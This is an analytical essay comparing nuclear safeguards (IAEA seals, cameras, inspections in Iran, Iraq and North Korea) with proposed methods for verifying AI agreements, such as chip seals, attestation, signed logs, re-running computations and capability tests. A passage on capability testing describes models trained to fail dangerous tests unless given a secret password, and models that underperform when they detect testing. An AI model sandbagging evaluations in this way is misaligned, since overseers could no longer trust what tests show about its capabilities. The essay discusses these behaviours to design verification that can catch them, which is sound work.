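Plutonium accounts work because nobody can take plutonium without leaving less behind. The same is true of chips, but not of model weights. An employee can copy a developer's file of weights a thousand times and leave the original in place, so even an accurate inventory would show nothing missing.

Copying is also quick. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could move it out of the building in less than 15 minutes. Inspectors could monitor how much data leaves a data centre, but a developer sends large amounts to its customers every day, and someone could hide a slow copy in that traffic or carry the file out on a disk.

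Nuclear safeguards similarly cannot account for knowledge. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and no material balance could have recorded the loss. But Pakistan still needed years to build plants and enrich uranium before it had a weapon. Somebody who copies a model's weights already has the finished product, and needs far fewer chips to run it than the developer needed to train it. An inspectorate that counted chips could limit how many copies ran at once on a large scale, but it could not tell from its accounts whether any copies existed.

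## Keeping knowledge intact between inspections

An inventory records the material in a plant on the day inspectors count it. They may not return for months, and measuring everything again at each visit would take too long. The IAEA therefore tries to establish that nobody has touched the material since the last measurement. It calls this assurance "continuity of knowledge". The methods that provide it, mainly seals and cameras, are called "containment and surveillance".

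### How an old measurement stays valid

Suppose inspectors measure a can of plutonium in March and seal it. In June they check the seal, and they also check the can for cuts or fresh welds, since a thief could cut through the bottom without touching the seal. If both are intact, they can accept the March figure without opening the can.

The simplest seal is a metal cap, about the size of a coin, that closes over the ends of a wire. Before issuing it, the IAEA photographs the scratches inside, which differ on every cap. An inspector later removes the seal and sends it to Vienna, where staff compare the scratches with the photograph. This would expose a forged cap even if it had the right serial number, but the result can take weeks. Electronic seals are quicker because an inspector can read them on the spot. They send pulses of light around a loop of optical fibre and record the time whenever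 somebody opens the loop. The agency verified about 27,900 seals in 2021, roughly a hundred for each of its approximately 275 core inspectors.

Cameras monitor places where material moves too often to seal, such as a pond for spent fuel. They take pictures at intervals shorter than the time a thief would need to remove the material. Loading spent fuel into a shielded cask takes hours, so a picture every few minutes is enough. The camera has its own battery and sits in a box that shows whether anyone has opened it. It also attaches a digital signature to each picture, which is a code computed from the picture and a secret key. If somebody edits the picture, the signature no longer matches.

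Other instruments, such as the bundle counters at CANDU reactors, measure material with no inspector present. At Natanz in Iran, a monitor on the pipework continuously measured the enrichment of the uranium gas from its pressure and the gamma rays that uranium-235 gives off.

Some of these instruments transmit their data to the agency. An American Nuclear Society fact sheet from about 2021 lists 137 remotely monitored facilities, about a tenth of all those under safeguards. Remote transmission saves some visits and lets the agency find out quickly that a camera has failed, instead of discovering months of missing pictures at the next inspection. But the state controls the electricity and communication lines and can cut both.

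### When a seal breaks or a camera stops

Most device failures have ordinary causes, such as a power outage or a forklift snagging a wire. After a failure, inspectors first check whether another device covered the same period. For material that is hard to measure again, they often install two devices that work on different principles, such as a seal and a camera, because one fault is unlikely to disable both.

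If nothing covered the gap in monitoring, inspectors measure the material again, usually on a random sample. This is tedious but possible for cans in a storeroom. It is much harder for spent fuel in a welded cask, which nobody can open without heavy shielding, so inspectors may have to compare the radiation outside the cask with an earlier reading.

When material has changed form or been moved, inspectors can only reconstruct what happened from operating records and physical traces, as they did in South Africa. North Korea prevented one such reconstruction in 1994. The agency wanted to know how much plutonium the Yongbyon reactor had made in earlier years, and could have worked this out from selected fuel rods if it knew where each had been in the core. That spring, North Korea unloaded about 8,000 rods without letting inspectors select any and set them aside. Inspectors could still count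 all the rods, but could no longer use them to reconstruct the reactor's history.

A new count can fill a gap in inspectors' knowledge only if they know what total to expect. In Iran they had an expected total for enriched uranium but not for centrifuges, so they could recover more of their lost knowledge about the uranium.

### Iran's centrifuges, 2021 to 2022

Under a 2015 deal with six world powers and the EU, Iran let the IAEA monitor much more than its safeguards agreement required, including the workshops that made centrifuge parts. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to abandon its commitments a year later. On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped carrying out those commitments altogether, along with the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1.

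The cameras in the workshops kept running, but Iran held the recordings and said it would hand them over only if the United States lifted its sanctions. In June 2021, sabotage at a workshop in Karaj, which Iran blamed on Israel, destroyed one of the agency's four cameras there. That September, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that Iran's failure to provide access to the monitoring equipment was "seriously compromising" continuity of knowledge, according to the International Crisis Group. In June 2022, Iran removed all the equipment installed under the deal, including 27 cameras and the enrichment monitor at Natanz.

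The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concludes that the agency no longer knows how many centrifuges or how much heavy water and uranium ore concentrate Iran has made, and cannot restore that knowledge. Inspectors could still count the centrifuges installed in the declared enrichment plants, which held more than 20,000 by June 2025. But the workshops could have made others and stored them elsewhere, and nobody outside Iran had a production total to compare with the count.

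The enriched uranium was better documented, because the ordinary safeguards agreement still covered it and inspectors kept visiting the plants.

### The uranium that inspectors have not seen since June 2025

On 12 June 2025, the day the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, Iran told the agency that it intended to establish another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The agency arranged to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the agency cancelled the visit and stopped all field work. The United States bombed three sites on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw its inspectors, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation.

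Until then inspectors had known the stockpile well. They had visited Fordow on 10 June and the pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June. Of Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent (about 10.6 significant quantities), the IAEA had verified 432.9 kilograms and estimated the other 8.

On the day of the first attacks, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any material it moved out of a safeguarded facility. Iran has since told the agency nothing about where the uranium is.

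Inspections resumed for a while at sites the bombing had missed, starting with the Bushehr nuclear power plant in late August. In Cairo on 9 September, Grossi and Araghchi agreed on procedures for the rest, and Iran promised a report on the bombed facilities. Iran cancelled that agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on the stockpile. Even so, by late February 2026 the IAEA had visited 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities at least once. The thirteenth, a power plant in the early stages of construction, had no nuclear material. Inspectors had not entered any of the bombed facilities, and Iran had not provided the promised report.

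The agency was most concerned about a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The Institute for Science and International Security's *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Site* (2026) describes satellite images from 29 January that show dump trucks carrying soil towards the tunnels and construction vehicles burying one entrance. The northernmost entrance still appeared to be open, with vehicles nearby. The agency also saw regular traffic and asked to verify the material. Grossi said in March that he believed much of the most highly enriched uranium was in the tunnels. Satellite images cannot confirm this, because cylinders of uranium gas are small enough to be taken away in an ordinary truck.

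On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency stopped field work for the second time. It returned only to Bushehr, on 1–3 June and 12–15 September. The reactor there runs on Russian fuel enriched to about 4.5 per cent, so the only site inspectors could visit was among the least worrying. By November they had gone 17 months without verifying material they aim to check monthly.

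Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes the agency's confidential report of 13 November. Although the Isfahan plant counts as declared, the agency still did not know exactly where it was or whether it contained nuclear material. The agency had not seen the design plans either, despite offering in February to examine them in Tehran. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* places the plant inside the tunnel complex, and diplomats told Reuters they believed the same.

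### Iran's reasons and the Western reply

Iran told the agency in February 2026 that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Iran complained in November that the US president was publicly threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities. Iran also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, asked the agency to keep what it learned confidential, and said it would resume full inspections once conditions allowed. Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible for the disruption would mean blaming the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

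The IAEA answered in February that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of perceived threats. The United States, Britain, France and Germany agree. Their September statement, published by the UK government as *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), accepts that safety concerns had affected inspections, but says that no technical or nuclear safety reason now prevents inspections of the bombed sites and that the safeguards agreement cannot be suspended. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the four governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" in November. At the end of that month, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation was still rejecting the agency's demands.

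Iran is right that the agency stopped work both times because of the attacks, and the agency has called the situation unprecedented. But the attacks do not explain why Iran has not sent a written report, which would not require an inspector to visit a damaged building. Iran's worry about confidentiality is the better explanation. In a full report, Iran would have to state where the uranium is, and one of the four governments demanding the report has bombed its nuclear sites. This fear is understandable, but it does not release Iran from its agreement.

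The agency's latest suggestion is that Iran take "incremental steps", which it hopes could lead back to normal inspection, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

### What an attack does to inspectors' knowledge

Bombing a site can destroy seals and cameras and drive inspectors out of the country. It also gives the owner a good reason to move the material without telling anyone. Even if inspectors are allowed to count the material again, the bombing can make that count unreliable. Some cylinders at Isfahan or Fordow may have burst or been buried under rubble. Suppose inspectors eventually found 400 of the 440.9 kilograms of Iran's most highly enriched uranium. Iran could attribute the missing 40.9 kilograms to the bombing, and inspectors might be unable to prove otherwise. That amount would contain about 24.5 kilograms of uranium-235,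 almost one significant quantity.

The strikes also destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, which reduced Iran's capacity to enrich uranium but made its nuclear activities harder to track. Governments had a reliable figure for the stockpile before June 2025, but afterwards they had to guess where it was. Whether the damage to the plants justified this loss of knowledge is a military and political judgement that safeguards cannot settle, but governments considering an attack should take the loss into account.

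An AI agreement could prepare for such a break by specifying where an operator may move equipment in an emergency, how soon it must report the move, and who may see the report. Iran and the IAEA had to negotiate their procedures three months after the bombing started, and the resulting agreement lasted ten weeks.

### Seals and logs for AI chips

In a data centre, seals would save inspectors from recounting chips. Some current racks hold 72 AI chips each, so 100,000 chips would fill about 1,400 racks, and an inspector could check one seal per rack. But unlike a can of plutonium, a rack needs repairs. If 3 per cent of the chips failed every year and technicians replaced them one at a time, they would have to open racks about eight times a day. Metal caps would be impractical at that rate. An electronic seal that technicians could open and close would work better, with a camera to show what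 they took out and put in.

A seal on the door doesn't reveal changes made through the network, so inspectors would need evidence from the chips themselves to detect them. In a process called remote attestation, recent Nvidia data-centre chips can use a secret key installed at the factory to sign a report on their identity and firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. The report can show that a chip is genuine and runs approved firmware, but not whether it is training a forbidden model.

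Attestation was designed mainly to protect a customer's data from others who use or run the same machines. An inspectorate would have to guard against the owner, who has the hardware and plenty of time. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a probe costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD server processors. With those keys, they could also fake part of the evidence that an Nvidia chip was running in its protected mode. An inspectorate would therefore need to seal the hardware as well as check its signatures.

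A signed log could record how much computing each chip did between inspections. Every few minutes, a meter could add an entry containing the latest figures and a hash of the previous entry, then sign it. Changing an old entry would alter every later hash, so if the data centre sent the newest hash to the inspectorate each hour, it could not rewrite earlier entries unnoticed. But the signatures would show only that nobody had changed the entries after they were recorded, not that the readings were accurate, so the owner could still falsify the log by tampering with the meter.

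| Tool | What it could show | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic seals and signed cameras | Whether somebody opened a rack or moved chips | In routine use at nuclear sites; would need adapting to data centres |
| Enclosures that erase their keys when somebody drills into them | Whether somebody reached the circuits inside | On sale for small security devices, such as those banks use; at the design or prototype stage for AI servers |
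| Remote attestation | Whether a chip is genuine and runs approved firmware | On sale, but not secure against an owner with physical access |
| Signed, linked logs | Whether somebody altered past entries | The cryptography is in common use; a meter that inspectors could trust is still a prototype at best |
| Devices that intercept data between chips | What kind of work the chips are doing | Mostly proposals and prototypes |

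The enclosures are harder to build for AI servers than for banks' security modules. A security module is a small card that produces little heat, so its maker can wrap the circuits completely in a mesh of fine wires. An AI server gives off many kilowatts of heat and needs openings for coolant pipes and thick bundles of cable, any of which could let an intruder in.

### Gaps that a recount cannot close

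If the monitoring failed, inspectors could later recount the chips and check them against the register, much as they could reweigh Iran's uranium if they were allowed to see it. But they could not measure how much computing the chips had done in the meantime. That gap is more like the one at Iran's centrifuge workshops, where inspectors did not observe production and have no reliable total of what was made.

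The longest tolerable gap in monitoring depends on the developer's computing capacity. Chips that can perform 10^27 FLOP a year can perform about 2.7 × 10^24 in a day, so they would reach a limit of 10^26 FLOP in about 37 days and a limit of 1.1 × 10^25 in four. To keep unobserved computing below a tenth of the limit, inspectors would have to restore monitoring within about 3.7 days under the higher limit and within ten hours under the lower one. A 17-month gap, like the one in Iran, would allow 14 training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

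Some outside records would survive a gap in monitoring. The electricity company could tell inspectors whether the site had been drawing full power. If the site had been nearly idle, inspectors could rule out a large training run there. If it had been busy, they could not tell from the bill whether it had spent the month on a forbidden training run or on answering customers' questions. The developer's own logs might show which, but the developer could have forged them during the gap.

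Copying model weights leaves even less evidence, since it does not alter the registered file. A developer that had trained a forbidden model could move the finished file elsewhere and wipe the machines while leaving all the chips in their racks.

An AI inspectorate should therefore put more effort into preventing gaps than the IAEA does, with duplicate instruments and remote alarms. It could also require the operator to keep any racks whose monitoring had failed switched off until an inspector arrived. This rule would need only existing technology, either a sealed power switch or a meter on a separate supply, and it would give the operator a strong reason to keep the cameras working. A shutdown would be expensive for a company whose customers depend on those racks, so inspectors would have to be able to arrive within hours. The rule would do nothing against a government that had decided to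 expel the inspectors.

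## Checking what declared facilities are used for

A plant's accounts can balance and its seals can stay intact while it makes uranium for a bomb. Suppose an enrichment plant declares that it enriches uranium only to 4 per cent, for reactor fuel. Its operator brings in undeclared natural uranium, enriches it to 90 per cent and takes the product away. No declared uranium is missing, because none of it went into the bomb. Inspectors call this misuse, as distinct from diversion, which is the removal of declared material. The IAEA's 2006 model approach for centrifuge plants treats detecting misuse and detecting diversion as separate aims, according to *On Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) UF6 Tests for 1.5" Sch40 SS Pipe*, a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States.

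Misusing an enrichment plant would barely reduce its fuel output. One significant quantity of 90 per cent enriched uranium takes about six tonnes of natural uranium and 5,400 separative work units. A large commercial plant can do 4 million units of work a year, so making that quantity would use little more than 0.1 per cent of its annual capacity. Production could also be fast. Goldston, Walker and Glaser calculated that a plant of this size could make 17 significant quantities a month if its operator reconfigured an eighth of it, started with ten days' production of 5 per cent enriched uranium and kept feeding in more from the other seven eighths.

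### Unannounced visits, swipes and monitors

The obvious way to catch misuse of an enrichment plant is to inspect the pipes in the centrifuge hall, but the halls contain the owners' most valuable designs, and disputes over access held up a standard inspection method for more than a decade. In November 1980, six countries with centrifuge technology joined the IAEA and Euratom in setting up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project to settle the matter (Menzel 1984, *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*). *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker 2017) uses released government documents to show that in late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared that the Netherlands, their partner in an enrichment venture, would agree its own terms for the plant at Almelo.

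The project concluded in February 1983 that inspectors would do much of their work outside the halls but could also enter them a limited number of times a year without advance notice. Unannounced entry matters because an operator who has rearranged the pipes needs time to restore their declared arrangement. Today the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can carry out an unannounced inspection within two hours of telling the operator. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment* describes a simple instrument that the project also recommended for use inside the halls. It shows only whether the gas in a pipe is below 20 per cent uranium-235, which is enough to detect a plant making highly enriched uranium while revealing little else about the centrifuges.

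Since the mid-1990s, inspectors have also wiped surfaces in and around plants with cotton cloth. Small gas leaks leave behind uranium particles too small to see, and a laboratory can measure the enrichment of a single particle. Cleaning rarely removes all of them. A particle shows that uranium of a certain enrichment was present, but not how much.

Continuous monitors measure uranium enrichment between inspectors' visits. The model at Natanz, which the IAEA removed in 2022 at Iran's request, works from outside the centrifuge halls, according to *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)*. The IAEA first used it there in 2016 and has since tested a successor with an American laboratory, as ANS's *IAEA, PNNL test new uranium enrichment monitor* reports. Inspectors still have to check the halls, because a monitor measures only the gas in its own pipe and an operator could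 draw gas off before it gets there.

### The 83.7 per cent particles at Fordow

In early 2023 the agency used two of these methods at Fordow, where Iran was openly enriching uranium to up to 60 per cent. Inspectors made an unannounced visit on 16 January, and later that day Iran made its undeclared change to the cascades. Inspectors discovered the change on their next unannounced visit, on 21 January. The following day they took swipe samples at the point where the operator samples its product, and the laboratory found particles enriched to up to 83.7 per cent, close to weapon-grade.

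Iran replied on 20 February that "unintended fluctuations in enrichment levels may have occurred" when it started 60 per cent production in November 2022, or when it replaced a feed cylinder. Such fluctuations are physically possible because a cascade that receives less gas produces a richer product. Daily Maverick (2023) noted that such spikes can be accidental but called this one relatively large.

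On 26 February the agency sampled the cylinder that had been collecting the product since November. The uranium in it was still enriched to no more than 60 per cent. This was good evidence that Iran had not filled the cylinder with more highly enriched uranium, but it did not rule out that Iran had drawn off richer gas elsewhere. Iran then supplied operating data, which the agency compared with its own measurements. In a letter of 30 March the agency judged the information "not inconsistent" with Iran's explanation and said it had no further questions at that stage.

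The IAEA had found nothing to contradict an accident, but it had not established that an accident was the cause. It also found no sign that Iran had accumulated uranium enriched above 60 per cent. Even so, the agency explained in its report of 31 May that it could confirm that no diversion had taken place only after evaluating the plant's yearly stocktaking. Inspectors had finished the stocktaking earlier that month, but the evaluation was still under way.

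In its February report, the IAEA presents these events as evidence that it can detect changes at Iranian plants in good time. That is fair for Fordow, where the two cascades, at the rate Iran reported that spring, would have needed five days to produce uranium containing half a kilogram of uranium-235, a fiftieth of a significant quantity. In the commercial plant that Goldston and colleagues describe, five days would be enough for nearly three significant quantities. Whatever Iran's reasons were, the sequence of events on 16 January is also a warning that an operator gains the most time by making a change just after inspectors leave. The only protection against this is that the inspectors might come back the next day.

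### What the chips were doing

The AI equivalent of misuse is a data centre declaring a permitted service, such as answering customers' questions, while using some of its chips for a prohibited training run. The developer doesn't have to remove any chips or alter the equipment. Inspectors at Fordow could sample three months of production from one cylinder, but a chip keeps no trace of what it computed last month, so AI inspectors would have to rely on records that the developer was required to make and store at the time.

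Baker and colleagues separate two questions that inspectors would need to answer about a declared data centre: whether the declared work took place, and whether the chips did anything else. The second question corresponds to misuse, but inspectors cannot answer it until they have answered the first.

A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available over 30 days. Suppose the developer declares that it used 6.9 million of them to serve customers and that the chips were idle or under repair for the rest. It names the model, registers its weights and stores a record of the questions and answers.

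Inspectors would begin with the signed logs. Besides recording how much a chip computed, a log could include certificates that a particular model produced a particular answer, or that particular code and data produced a particular model. Baker and colleagues report that a limited version of such certificates already exists as open-source software. For the certificates to cover everything a chip ran, the chip would have to refuse any software that did not issue them. A determined owner could still attack the chip's security, or disguise a training run so that it was certified as something else.

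The inspectorate would therefore repeat some of the work. For the customer service, it would pick stored questions at random, run them through the registered model and compare the answers with the stored ones. For a declared training run, it would use the copies of the model that the developer saved during the run. It would train one copy on the declared data and check whether the result matched the next copy. If a run had 1,000 segments between saved copies and the developer had invented 100 of them, checking 23 at random would give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one invented segment, using about 2.3 per cent of the original run's computation.

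The match would rarely be exact, because chips can add numbers in a different order each time and round them slightly differently. Inspectors would have to accept near matches, which would give developers some room to cheat. A developer might also construct files that pass the test without doing the training, and Baker and colleagues think further tests are necessary to catch this. The re-running also has to happen on machines that both sides trust not to leak the developer's code and weights, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order".

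Re-running also shows how long the work should have taken. If inspectors estimated from their sample that the service needed only 6 million chip-hours, 900,000 of the declared hours would be unexplained. On chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed, those hours would amount to about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If this happened every month for a year, the unexplained total would be 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well below a limit of 10^26 but above one of 1.1 × 10^25. The developer could reply that its software was inefficient, and it might be right. Inspectors would need their own estimate of how fast the chips ought to run, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved problems.

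### Power records and network limits

Electricity use gives inspectors a check that does not rely on the developer's software. A meter could show that chips were busy during hours when the developer declared them idle, or that they drew more power than the declared service needs. Metering is much less reliable for telling one kind of work from another. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, this is difficult when a state is trying to cheat, and somewhat easier if inspectors can see the code for a while and learn what the declared work looks like on the meter. A cheater could disguise a training run by adding pointless calculations until its power use resembled that of running a model for customers.

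Automatic monitors would also need a very low false-alarm rate. Goldston and colleagues make this point about monitors at enrichment plants, and it applies even more strongly to data centres because they have so many machines. Hourly readings from 1,400 racks add up to about 12 million a year. If one reading in a million set off a false alarm, inspectors would have to investigate about one a month.

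An inspectorate could limit what the chips are able to do, instead of working out afterwards what they did. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to keep exchanging results, whereas a chatbot sends out only text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. An outside connection of one megabyte per second could carry about a million characters of text each second. But it would take 23 days to send the updates from one training step of a trillion-parameter model, which total two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. A group working alone for a year could reach only about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below even the reduced limit.

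Limiting connection speed is the most promising method for a data centre that only serves text. It needs small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would never have to see the code. But developers can try to stay under the limit while training by compressing updates or exchanging them less often, and a service that produces video needs a faster connection. Reinforcement learning would be harder to exclude, because a model spends much of it generating answers, which looks just like serving customers. Such a limit would not work at a data centre with permission to train, so inspectors there would have to rely on logs and re-running computations.

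The table summarises what each method depends on. The entries for connection limits come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and the rest draw on Baker and colleagues.

| Method | Main assumption | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Signed workload certificates | The owner cannot break the chip's security | Limited version exists; insecure chips may need replacing |
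| Re-running samples | Both sides trust the cluster, and inspectors can recognise forged records | Partly unsolved; needs new trusted clusters |
| Devices that intercept traffic between chips | Inspectors can read the traffic, which may be encrypted | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Slow outside connections | Inspectors control every connection, and the service needs little data | Minor changes to existing technology |
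| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors know how much power the declared work should use | Can be added to existing chips; analysis unfinished |
| Staff interviews and whistleblowers | Enough people know about the violation, and somebody talks or lies badly | Usable with little preparation |

The method in the last row needs no new technology. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, so a developer would find it hard to hide a large training run from all its staff. But it could assign the run to a small, carefully chosen team, and Baker and colleagues expect such teams to need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

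Combining the methods works much better than using any one of them, because they have different weaknesses. A forged log has to match the power meter's readings, and whoever forges it has to avoid being reported by a colleague. But a developer will look for the question that inspectors are worst at answering. Excellent evidence that the declared service was genuine is of little use if inspectors cannot account for the remaining chip-hours.

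In at least one practical trial of a related technique, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, worked with Anthropic and the software organisation OpenMined to run safety tests on protected hardware without exposing the model or the tests. The trial is useful experience for an inspectorate, but Anthropic was a willing participant. Catching a state that controls the building and wants to deceive inspectors is much harder, and the two papers agree that most of the technical methods still need years of development.

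### When the instrument is a test

All these methods help inspectors establish which model a developer trained or ran, but not whether the model is dangerous. Inspectors can check compliance with a rule on training compute without knowing that. But a licence might also forbid the release of a model that could, for instance, help an amateur make a biological weapon, and inspectors would then have to measure what the model can do.

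An AI model's capability score depends on how testers obtain it, while a measurement of uranium enrichment largely does not. Enrichment is a ratio of atoms, so two competent laboratories that measure the same sample should get almost the same number, and measuring the uranium does not change how it behaves. Iran and the IAEA disagreed about how uranium at Fordow came to be enriched to 83.7 per cent, but they never disputed the figure.

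A model's test score depends on how many attempts testers allow. Suppose a model completes a difficult hacking task in one attempt out of ten. With a single attempt, it scores 10 per cent. If testers allow 20 attempts and count any success, its chance of success rises to 88 per cent, assuming the attempts are independent. A rule with a limit of 50 per cent would permit the model under the first procedure and forbid it under the second. The score also depends on the instructions testers write, the tools they provide and the money they spend on computing. An agreement would have to specify all of these, then revise them as users found better ways to get results from models.

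A score of zero is also hard to interpret. If a model fails all of 100 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That may be reassuring for a model that few people use, but not for one that answers millions of requests a day. Test results also go out of date. Uranium enriched to 4 per cent stays at that level until somebody puts it through more centrifuges, but a developer can make a tested model considerably more capable with new tools or a little extra training.

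A developer could also cheat by training a model to fail dangerous tasks unless the request contained a secret password. A model that detected that it was being tested might underperform even if its developer did not intend it to. One countermeasure is to train a copy of the model briefly on tasks similar to the test, which often brings out abilities it had not shown. This would require letting inspectors train the model, which is far more intrusive than letting them ask it questions.

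*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the science of such tests as in its early stages, and concludes that many important properties may remain impossible to verify even if inspectors can be sure they have the right model. Baker and colleagues add that a rule based on a benchmark score may not capture the harm governments want to prevent. For example, a model might pass a virology exam but be of little help in a laboratory.

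Capability tests are more like swipe samples than like an enrichment monitor. A particle enriched to 83.7 per cent proves that the plant produced uranium at that level, but a clean swipe does not prove that it never did. Similarly, completing a hacking task proves that a model can do it, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better tester. An inspectorate could therefore impose additional restrictions when a model succeeds on an agreed list of tasks, without exempting developers from the limit on training compute when their models fail. Developers would object that some successes overstate the danger, so they would need a way to challenge the choice of tasks, preferably before testing began.

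## Searching for facilities nobody declared

Iraq passed its IAEA inspections throughout the 1980s while it was secretly trying to build a bomb. Inspectors visited its declared reactors and fuel stores at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year, and as late as November 1990 they found all the declared uranium in place. Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment and reprocessing in other buildings of the same complex, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter. Iraq had never declared its main enrichment plant, at Tarmiya. The plant separated isotopes with huge magnets, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as wasteful.

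The programme came to light in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War. A defector told American officials about the magnets, and the UN Security Council gave the agency sweeping rights to search the country. *The IAEA’s Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) explains that the agency had no procedures for finding a secret programme with no obvious links to declared facilities. When a state's information was inadequate, the agency could in principle demand a special inspection, which went beyond the routine inspection points, but it did not know which place to ask for.

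Iraq's accounts had been correct but incomplete, and the agency has since tried to check for both correctness and completeness. In 1992 the Board reaffirmed that inspectors could hold special inspections anywhere in a state with a comprehensive agreement if they had reason to suspect unreported activities. A year later the agency launched Programme 93+2, which was meant to take two years. Its first part used powers the agency already had, such as taking environmental samples at declared plants and analysing everything known about a state together. The second part needed new consent from governments and became the Additional Protocol of 1997.

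### What the Additional Protocol added

Under a comprehensive agreement, a state reports its nuclear material and the plants that handle it. The protocol also requires it to report the surrounding industry, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and enrichment research that uses no nuclear material. The state must describe every building on a nuclear site, which would have covered the other half of Tuwaitha, and outline its plans for the next ten years. It must also report exports of specialised equipment every quarter, and the agency can ask the buyer's government to confirm the purchase. If the buyer has declared nothing that needs such equipment, inspectors can ask what it is for.

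The protocol's complementary access lets inspectors investigate in person, within limits. They must give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they want to see another building at a site they are already visiting. They can look around, take samples, use radiation detectors and examine certain records. They can visit a nuclear site without any particular suspicion, but they can visit most other declared places only to resolve an open question. At a place the state has not declared, they must begin with environmental samples, and may look around and use radiation detectors only if the samples leave the question open. A state that cannot let them in may offer a neighbouring location or some other way to settle the matter.

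According to the IAEA's director general, inspectors using complementary access in 2019 and 2020 found man-made uranium particles at Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan, three undeclared locations in Iran. Iran kept inspectors out of Varamin and Marivan for about seven months, despite the 24-hour rule. Years later the agency was still asking Iran to explain the particles.

These samples are the closest thing inspectors have to a detector for secret plants. The IAEA's 2025 report on strengthening safeguards lists 26 laboratories qualified to analyse them, spread across 13 countries and the European Commission, so no single government controls the results. The protocol also allows sampling of air, water and soil across a whole region, but only after the Board approves the procedures, which it has not done.

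The IAEA can obtain satellite images without a state's permission. It buys ordinary photographs as well as radar images, which can be taken at night and through cloud. Satellite images are its main source of information on North Korea, which expelled its inspectors in 2009. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, a Reuters story from November 2026, reports that North Korea has built an extension to its original enrichment plant at Yongbyon. An image can show such a building going up, but not how highly the centrifuges inside enrich uranium. Analysts also compare a state's declarations with trade data and published research. For example, a paper on laser enrichment would raise questions if it came from a university that the state had not declared as doing nuclear research.

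The protocol's main weakness is that it is voluntary. On 30 June 2025, 47 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had no protocol in force, though most of them have little nuclear industry. Carlson and colleagues counted 63 states in 2020 with both a comprehensive agreement and nuclear facilities, and 54 of those had a protocol in force. But a state can stop applying the protocol, as Iran did in 2021, or decline it when starting a nuclear programme.

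Saudi Arabia's planned nuclear agreement with the United States would give IAEA inspectors access only to declared sites, at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on site. Grossi called this "a very satisfactory outcome" for that agreement. Such access would help inspectors catch the misuse of a declared plant, but it would not have got them into Iraq's undeclared site at Tarmiya.

An AI agreement should therefore give inspectors access to undeclared places from the start, since adding it later would require every government's consent again. National laws would also have to bind companies that develop no AI, such as electricity suppliers and chip distributors, because they would have much of the evidence about a hidden data centre.

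### Two tests of the special inspection

In its first inventory, submitted in May 1992, North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium and said it had separated it on a single occasion in 1990. Inspectors took swipes and waste samples at the reprocessing plant to determine when the reprocessing had happened. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, and reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated that North Korea had reprocessed fuel in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste also did not match the declared product.

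The waste from earlier reprocessing could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made. American satellite images showed two places where it seemed to have stored waste, one of them hidden under fresh soil and trees. North Korea said they were military sites and refused to let inspectors in. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection, and the Board took the unusual step of looking at the American images. North Korea refused again and announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance, less than a year after laboratory results had contradicted its account. Inspectors never learned how much plutonium it had made.

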